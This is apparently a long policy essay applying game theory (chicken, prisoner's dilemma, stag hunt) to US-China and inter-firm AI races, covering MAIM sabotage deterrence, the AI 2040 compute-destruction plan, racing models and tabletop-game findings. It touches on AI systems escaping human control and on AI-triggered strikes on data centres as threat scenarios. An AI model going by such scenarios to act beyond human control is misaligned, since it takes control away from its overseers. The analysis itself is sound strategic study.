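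The chance that each side races equals temptation divided by the sum of temptation and S − P, the loss from colliding instead of yielding. A worse collision therefore makes racing rarer. If P fell from 25 to 0, each side would race 20 percent of the time, and both would race 4 percent of the time. A worse defeat makes racing more common. If the loser's payoff fell from 20, its value in the extended RAND model behind this example, to −30, each side would race 80 percent of the time, and both would race 64 percent. Two rivals might therefore both prefer yielding to colliding and still collide more often than not.

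### Throwing away the steering wheel

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up its own freedom to choose. The strategist Herman Kahn illustrated this with a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then knows that the first can't swerve, so he has to swerve himself to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown out and hasn't already thrown out his own.

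Governments can do something similar by staking their reputation on a public promise, or by putting soldiers where an attack would have to kill them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling gave the example of the American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of a war. In an AI race, a government might pass a law that forbade its own officials to slow developers down. A rival that was still free to choose would then have a reason to yield, but if it had just passed the same law, neither government could slow its developers.

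A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a small provocation, but it can take a step that might escalate beyond its control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured the brink as a slope on which people may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which they decide whether to jump. In brinkmanship, each side moves further down the slope, hoping the other will back down first.

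The payoffs determine how much risk of collision each side might accept. Suppose a player that stands firm either wins or ends in a collision. If its alternative is to yield, it will stand firm at any risk of collision up to 73 percent ((80 − 40)/(80 − 25)). If its alternative is a return to mutual restraint, it will accept a risk of only 18 percent ((80 − 70)/(80 − 25)). A country that starts a crisis in the hope of winning therefore has a reason to back out early, as long as its rival still offers restraint. Once that offer is gone, both sides will accept a risk of up to 73 percent.

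A race to build advanced AI resembles this slope even if nobody intends a threat, because every month of hurried work adds to the chance of losing control. But Schelling's threat works because the danger ends when the other side complies. In an AI race, much of the danger remains after one side yields, because the winner is still building its system.

### Telling chicken from the prisoner's dilemma

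The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971). He thought that arms races and alliances between wary states usually resembled the prisoner's dilemma, while crises tended to resemble chicken. The two games differ in the sign of fear, so a crisis is a prisoner's dilemma if a government that was sure the other side would stand firm would fight, and chicken if it would back down.

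Threats to retaliate are credible in a prisoner's dilemma, but a government playing chicken would regret carrying one out, so it has to bluff or use Schelling's tactics.

Suppose A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the running example and B has the chicken payoffs. A races whatever B does, so B yields, leaving A with 80 and B with 40. Snyder and Paul Diesing later named this game "called bluff". A government that shares Compton's ranking therefore has a reason to hide it, and every government has a reason to talk as if it would rather be dead than Red. This makes speeches poor evidence about which game the rivals are in.

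Mistaking one game for the other does harm in either direction. Firmness might make a rival playing chicken back down, but it would confirm the suspicions of a rival in a stag hunt, who would then race. An offer of restraint might reassure a rival in a stag hunt, but a rival playing chicken could take it as a sign that the other side was about to back down.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

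In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to the AI race. They don't expect any great power to stand by while a rival builds superintelligence. Each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The attacks range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

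*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how the proposal is supposed to make this standoff safer. States would discuss which developments they would not tolerate and how they would respond to each, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it as a step towards war. The aim is to delay superintelligence for some years while states build a more reliable system of verification.

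Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer a strike with, while the United States and China both have them.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A country that gives up its AI programme loses it just as surely as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. They are right if sabotage only undoes a racer's progress. In the chicken example, a country that races alone gets 80 if nobody stops it, compared with 70 if it holds back. If sabotage reduced its payoff to 70, it could never do worse by racing than by holding back. But if sabotage reduced its payoff to 40, because it had wasted its investment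 and fallen behind, it would hold back once the chance of successful sabotage was above 25 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a rival that won't stop, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but it does less to show that threats produce mutual restraint, since a country that carries on after sabotage is still racing.

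### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Whether the threat restrains the rival depends on what the threatener would do if the rival ignored it. Suppose a country gets 40 by letting its rival win, 70 by stopping the rival's project without a war, and 0 if attacking the project starts a war. It should attack if the chance of war is below 43 percent. If lock-in cut the value of letting the rival win to 10, it should attack at any chance below 86 percent. Lock-in makes the threat more believable, and war more likely if the rival ignores it.

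Planting a hidden fault in a data centre's cooling system carries little risk of war, so a threat to do it works much like a penalty for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A missile strike on a data centre outside Washington or Beijing might carry so much risk of war that the threatener would rather yield than launch it. If so, the threat is a move in a game of chicken.

The kind of attack a country has to threaten depends on how well its rival is protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. Their argument supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against heavy protection. But the same protection would stop thieves from copying a model. A government that leaves its laboratories open to sabotage has to trust its rival to use that access only to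 enforce restraint.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the option of a non-nuclear attack might make a strike more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response from a victim that also wanted to avoid nuclear war. If the attacker was wrong, the limited attack would escalate into nuclear war.

### Red lines, poor visibility and dispersed computers

Deterrence also requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would allow states to agree on earlier red lines.

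They also argue that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice. Automation of research can increase by a few percent a month, and no single month's increase would seem worth a war. Schelling illustrated this problem with a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little further. A state that meant to cross a vague line would probably do it the same way.

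Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warns that states see little of each other's progress and may face sudden jumps in capability. Rehman and his colleagues fear attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right, but their proposal reduces the dangers only if states accept the inspections as well as the threats, because the threats alone would make states readier to attack without making them better informed.

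Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether victims could tell who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a country no matter who is behind it. But a country whose training run fails for no obvious reason can't tell whether it has crossed a line, so it can't learn where the line is.

The attacker also needs a target it can hit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. If developers learned to train models across many smaller sites, an attacker would have to strike many times. With an independent 5 percent chance of starting a war per strike, ten strikes would carry a 40 percent chance, just under the 43 percent threshold, and twelve would carry a 46 percent chance. Copies of a model are also much easier to hide than the computers that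 trained it, so a country might lose its data centres but keep its lead.

### Data centres as hostages

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions MAIM alongside a newer plan to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening data centres. The newer plan is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario that its team recommends rather than predicts. In it, the two governments agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The world keeps building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, the race would restart with far more computing power than before.

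To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes two methods in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. He wants it to be too damaging to both sides for either to use it over a tariff, but not too damaging to use to stop a bid for total power.

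Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) questions whether a country would destroy a rival's data centres for breaking an agreement. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, the United States would not destroy China's data centres, because China would destroy American ones. The fear of retaliation would then protect the country that broke the agreement.

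The destruction would also have to reach well beyond data centres, because a cheater could otherwise rebuild using its chip factories and robots. Plan A therefore exposes those to destruction too. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. China would lose ground to the United States. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but mutual destruction would return it to about a tenth.

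Waiting would be dangerous as well. Forethought estimates that computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) about five times faster. On that assumption, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that spent a few days deciding whether to respond might be too late.

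Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He imagines a future American president who believes alignment researchers have solved enough problems to go ahead. Other countries disagree, but they might be "too chicken" to wreck their economies over something that will probably turn out fine, so the United States "calls their bluff". He thinks this would still be better than a race today, because everyone would have had years to study the risks and countries that feared conquest would destroy the chips. His plan would therefore stop the projects that frighten rivals most, but it would be much weaker against a project they thought had, say, a 10 percent chance of disaster.

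Forethought suggests removing the human decision by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation. Like throwing out the steering wheel in chicken, this would make the threat believable, but it would also make every false alarm more dangerous. If such a system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of destroying both economies by mistake over a decade would be almost 10 percent. The plan would also give weapons to AI systems under an agreement meant to guard against losing control of them.

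A less drastic method might work better. A government that supplies the codes could withhold them from a tenth of its rival's chips for a week, then from half. Each step would do the government little enough harm that its rival would believe the threat, and would raise the risk of a wider break, much like a step down Schelling's slope. The rival could do the same, so both would be playing chicken with their economies, but they would have many chances to stop.

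Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A country that expected to lose its computers might use them while it still could, or attack first. Nuclear submarines create less of this pressure because they can survive an attack and retaliate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives plenty of detail on how each side could destroy the other's computers but almost none on how they would make decisions together. In a game of chicken, agreed rules about who gives way in a given dispute might prevent more collisions than a better weapon would.

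### Yielding for ever

In ordinary crises, the side that yields can bargain again. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 after John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev still had nuclear weapons and could cause trouble elsewhere if Kennedy broke his word. A country that yields in a contest for permanent control gives up this ability to retaliate if the winner breaks a promise.

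How well the winner would treat the loser therefore matters as much as who wins. If the loser could count on decent treatment, its payoff S in the chicken example might rise from 40 to 55. Each side would then race 25 percent of the time instead of 40, and both would race about 6 percent of the time instead of 16. The likely winner would benefit too, because its rival would have less reason to attack. If a successful strike is worth 70 to the rival and war is worth 0, the rival would strike only when the chance of war was below 21 percent, instead of 43.

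As with a windfall clause, nobody could force the winner to keep its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Kokotajlo says other countries would let the United States go ahead only if convinced that its AI had goals "reasonably good" for them. That is one reason his plan requires AI developers to publish how they train their models.

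If software can preserve a ruler's goals for centuries, it might preserve a guarantee to the losing side equally well. The loser's experts would have to inspect the system before it became too powerful for anyone to correct, and check that it really had the goals its builders claimed. At present, even the builders can't reliably check this. Until they can, the side that yields would be better protected by something it already holds, such as control of some of the codes that keep the winner's chips running.

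## Rival states

Real rivals are rarely equal, unlike those in most of the examples so far. A state that leads in AI may face a different game from the state behind it, even if both see the same dangers, because extra speed helps a state that expects to lose much more than one that expects to win anyway.

### The race to cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system, and each decides how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, but the less careful the winner has been, the more likely a disaster that ruins everyone. "Enmity" in the model measures how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins safely than if the team itself does.

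An example with two teams shows why enmity matters. Suppose a team gains one unit of speed by dropping all its precautions and half a unit by dropping half of them. One team is 0.1 ahead, and both know it. If the leader takes a share s of full precautions, the trailing team can overtake it by taking slightly less than s − 0.1. The trailing team will do so only if it prefers winning with that little care to letting the more careful leader win. With enmity e, this means that s − 0.1 must exceed (1 − e)s, so the leader can stay ahead if s is no higher than 0.1/e. If enmity is total (e = 1), the leader can take at most a tenth of full precautions and stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If e is 0.2, it can take half, and the chance falls to 50 percent.

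Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This supports Tan's worry that monitoring could push the side that is behind to speed up, and complicates the case for assurance. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a state was keeping an agreement without revealing how far its research had got.

### When the leader and the laggard want different things

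Roussel and colleagues build on that model, but their two states choose only between racing and pausing. Four quantities decide what each state does:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and economic size. At zero the states are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
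- C is the cost to each state of an AI that escapes control. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability s, set at 0.85, which leaves the 15 percent risk mentioned earlier. A state that pauses and wins runs no risk of catastrophe. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, that is a factor of about 4.5.

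Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) for the leader and 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) for the laggard. Each state then has two thresholds:

- Cooperation threshold = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1
- Unilateral-break threshold = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

If C is above the cooperation threshold, the state will pause as long as its rival does, so it has no temptation to race. If C is above the unilateral-break threshold, the state will pause even if its rival races, so it has no fear that would make it race. Both thresholds rise with L. The laggard is more likely to lose, so it takes the prospect of a worse catastrophe to make it pause.

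Comparing C with the four thresholds gives four "worlds", which differ in their equilibria.

| World | Equilibrium | Closest classic game |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Harmony |
| Preemption | Both race | Prisoner's dilemma, or a tempted laggard facing a leader that would pause if the laggard did |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Stag hunt |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None |

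Chicken is missing because the formulas never produce temptation without fear unless C is negative, which would make a catastrophe a benefit.

The next table applies the formulas with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so the winner takes everything. The last column uses C = 3.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader's thresholds (cooperation, break) | Laggard's thresholds (cooperation, break) | World |
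|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6, 8.9 | 1.6, 8.9 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4, 4.3 | 2.8, 13.4 | Trust |
| 0.13 | 79% | 0.1, 3.2 | 3.1, 14.5 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 88% | −0.4, 1.4 | 3.6, 16.4 | Subversion |

The danger is the same in every row, and only the size of the lead changes. When the lead is small, both states would pause if they trusted each other. At a lead of 0.13, the laggard is tempted to race whatever the leader does, and the leader races to avoid losing to it. At 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause even though the laggard races.

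Working out the payoffs at two of these points shows how differently the two states see the same situation.

| Point | State | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Δ = 0.1) | Leader | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.07 |
| Trust (Δ = 0.1) | Laggard | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Subversion (Δ = 0.2) | Leader | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.49 | −0.15 |
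| Subversion (Δ = 0.2) | Laggard | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.41 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

At the Trust point both states have stag hunt preferences, but they need very different amounts of assurance. By the belief threshold formula, the leader should pause if it thinks the laggard is at least 17 percent likely to pause, while the laggard needs to think the leader is at least 86 percent likely to. With no gap between them, the threshold would be 48 percent for both. A leader that wants a pause should therefore put more effort into proving its own restraint than into checking its rival's.

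At the Subversion point, the laggard has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, while the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, it raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and the world's chance of catastrophe from zero to nearly 6 percent. The remedies for the classic games don't quite fit, because the leader already prefers to pause, and its promise to do so would not stop the laggard from racing. But the laggard gains only 0.03 by racing, while the leader loses 0.43. If the leader could guarantee the loser an eighth of what victory is worth, W would fall to 0.875 and the laggard would pause too. However, as with a windfall clause, the winner of a contest for lock-in could take the guarantee back.

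### How much the model can bear

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes about as bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. These researchers were judging advanced AI in general, not the chance that a government in a hurry would lose control of its own system, which could be much higher or lower.

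The figure matters because, in the formulas, it is the risk of racing and also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one. A higher risk makes racing against a paused rival less tempting and being left behind more frightening. For two equal states with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, a 5 percent risk puts the thresholds at 2.9 and 5.2, and a 30 percent risk puts them at 0.6 and 21. If C is 2, raising the risk from 5 to 15 percent moves the states from Preemption to Trust. If C is 6, the same increase moves them from Safe Harmony to Trust.

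The model also defines a pause oddly. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and still collects the winner's advantage. The leader usually wins that contest too, so the laggard in the Subversion example gets only 0.12 from mutual restraint. A moratorium that kept anyone from winning would leave the laggard independent. If it valued its independence at more than 0.15, it would have no reason to race alone. The difference between a careful race and no race, which mattered in comparing the RAND and LessWrong models, therefore matters most to the state that is behind.

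Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always wins. A larger σ only makes the result depend more on luck. This still favours restraint, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. With σ at 0.2 and C at 3, two equal states are in Safe Harmony instead of Trust.

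Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the single choice is unrealistic. They expect that, in a longer game, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than acting before its rival. Subversion looks especially unstable over time, because a laggard that races while the leader pauses will narrow the gap. In the example, the leader would start racing again once its advantage fell below about 0.14, and both states would then be in Preemption. A leader might therefore be able to pause alone for a while, but its lead would shrink. The model also ends when one state succeeds, although they note that the loser might later build its own system.

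### Races around a table

People playing governments can make moves that a model with two choices leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, run between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it devises itself, and divides its research effort among projects, some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. The teams try to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll at the end helps decide whether the system is safe.

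In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing. The attacker was usually a state allied with its own companies, and it typically used a cyber operation to halt the rival's research or steal it. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved the outcome. These attacks resemble the sabotage threatened in deterrence plans, except that the players hadn't agreed on any red lines beforehand.

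Agreements did little better. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying. The more effort had gone into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. The facilitators also offered almost every team that was ready to deploy its final system the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

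Players in a stag hunt would also cheat if they expected others to, so the cheating does not prove that the teams were in a prisoner's dilemma. A facilitator could separate temptation from distrust by asking each team, before its secret choice, how likely it thought the others were to comply. A team that cheated while expecting the others to comply was tempted by the gain from cheating.

The games are weak evidence about governments in other ways too. The three facilitators helped design the exercise, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up the lessons, and they say that this biases the results. They had filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few counts. Some lessons follow from the rules, since the designers built the game so that companies would outrun governments that didn't plan ahead. The sessions lasted less than five hours on average, and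 each had a last turn after which nobody could retaliate. The players themselves also lost nothing if their countries lost.

The players also differed from real officials in what they believed. At least 39 games included people working or training in AI development or governance, and all the players knew that transformative AI was possible and could see roughly how near it was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would go to war so readily, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if its rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, much as Washington risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.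 The games are therefore more useful as a warning about the last months of a race than as a forecast of the years before.

The facilitators say they came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments as critical to a good outcome. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a guarantee was in place. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, the guarantee lowers W for both sides.

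### Who says there is a race

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues names three risks in its title: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the technology. It is most useful here for asking whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues trace the claim that they are racing mostly to Americans. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they have both inside knowledge and something to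 gain from a foreign threat.

Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously speaking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A reader's comment on *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on Roussel and colleagues' paper, says that China mainly wants to spread cheap models and robots through its industry. A single comment is weak evidence, but it refers to Chinese planning documents that anyone can check, including the latest five-year plan.

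Other evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. That is one company's plan, and Beijing's aims may differ, but a secret state programme would not appear in the public record. The sceptics are also not independent of one another. Leonard Dung co-wrote the triple-risk paper, *Against racing to AGI* and Roussel and colleagues' paper. Two of his co-authors on the last belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. The sceptics' reading of Chinese policy may still be right, but more sinologists would have to confirm it before anyone relied on it.

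If they are right, Roussel and colleagues' model can't produce the current situation. No positive value of C gives an equilibrium in which the leader races and the laggard holds back, because any C low enough to tempt the leader to race gives the laggard an even stronger reason to race. The two governments must therefore think they are playing different games. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the leader is tempted only if it thinks catastrophe is less than 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. A laggard that puts C at 3 will hold back against a racing leader only if it thinks W is below about 0.28, which would make sense if it expected to copy the winner's technology soon afterwards. It might also hold back because it doubts that superintelligence is coming.

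China's restraint would then depend on a belief, and American officials are trying hard to change that belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American view gains acceptance. Speeches that say the winner will take everything support a higher W.

### What became of the September dialogue

The two governments first discussed AI in this format in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts announcing the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi Jinping's visit later that month. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, but the texts are otherwise almost identical. The American name is little evidence of a race to superintelligence,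 since the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in control of the technology. The leaders met on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled two months after it was announced.

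Bessent afterwards described a narrower result, saying that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Public accounts do not make clear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the dialogue's promised November round. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

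### Temptation, fear or neither

Trump's responses to offers of restraint are the best evidence of American temptation. In September, just after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he made his November statement against global rules in Shenzhen, where Xi was urging the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump rejected the rules themselves, whereas a government held back only by distrust would have asked for proof that the offer was genuine.

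He may also think the danger is small. In Shenzhen he called the technology almost entirely good, with a few bad elements that needed care. In the model, a low C creates temptation just as a strong desire to win does. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and they cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the new safety institutes and Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI itself concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

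Fear is easier to find in American statements. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a claim about S, the payoff to a country that stops while its rival continues. On its own, the claim fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, and it is much weaker if China isn't racing. Beijing's fear is harder to see in public, but it has reason to be afraid, because the United States says that the winner will take everything and that the United States is winning.

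Much of the rest indicates neither. An incident channel helps both governments in any of the games, since neither wants an accidental war. Exchanging testing methods also suits both, because a rival losing control of its AI would hurt everyone. The agreement on military decisions covers how AI is used, so a state could keep it while racing to build a more powerful system. Xi's appeals to keep AI under human control are no more revealing. A laggard gains when the leader slows down, whether the laggard plans to slow down too or to catch up, so a Chinese government in the Subversion world would make the same appeals. Foreign minister Wang Yi's call in October for jointly discussed global rules (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026) is weak evidence for the same reason.

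Washington has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but in November Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips there, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government would want its rival to be slower in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, so the restriction doesn't show which game Washington thinks it is in.

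It may still change the game. Restrictions that work will widen the gap, and in the example with C at 3, a wider gap tempted the laggard to race alone when the two states could otherwise have trusted each other. A comfortable lead makes a pause safer for the United States, but it also makes a Chinese pause harder to get unless Washington offers the loser something. The public terms of the dialogue include no such offer.

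This evidence suggests that the United States is tempted by the prize as well as afraid of China, while China's preferences are uncertain. Even if Beijing would hold back against a restrained rival, better proof of its good faith wouldn't be enough to persuade Washington to hold back too, because doubt about China only partly explains Washington's reluctance. Washington would also have to see the danger as greater, or the prize as smaller, than it does now.

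## Rival firms

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they race both each other and foreign companies. A firm's temptation and fear determine which game it is playing, as a state's do, but its stakes differ and it is subject to a government.

### What a firm can win and lose

A firm that takes the lead gains mostly profit. Customers, investors and researchers move to whoever has the best model, so a firm that falls behind may struggle to pay for training the next one. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the passage. A firm can go bankrupt, but for most people involved in it, losing a market is much easier to bear than subjection to a hostile state. Shareholders can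 own stakes in several rivals, and staff can take jobs with the winner.

A firm also counts less of the damage from a disaster, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If a catastrophe cost society a hundred times the firm's value, the firm's own loss would be the same as in an ordinary bankruptcy. In RAND's model, this lowers c, the shared danger, and makes the firm more likely to be tempted. But the people who run the firm may care about more than its finances, and they would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

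Unlike a great power, a firm is subject to a government that can fine it, inspect it or shut it down. Cooperation is therefore much easier to enforce between firms than between the United States and China, if the government is willing to enforce it. A government may be unwilling if it sees its companies as champions in a race with a foreign power. It could also lose the power to enforce anything. If a firm's AI systems could outmatch the police and the army, firms would be competing for permanent control instead of profit, and the government could not punish the winner.

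### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm.

A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and outside the firms' control. The threshold represents the highest level of capability that alignment research and public institutions could handle at that date. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever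 firm caused it. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay unsafe until safety research catches up.

Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing. Two firms that advance together both earn more, so without the hazard neither would want to slow down.

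Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the first, both firms race at all times. In the second, called pacing, firms with equal capability advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait for it. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold its actual value.

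| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From there to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

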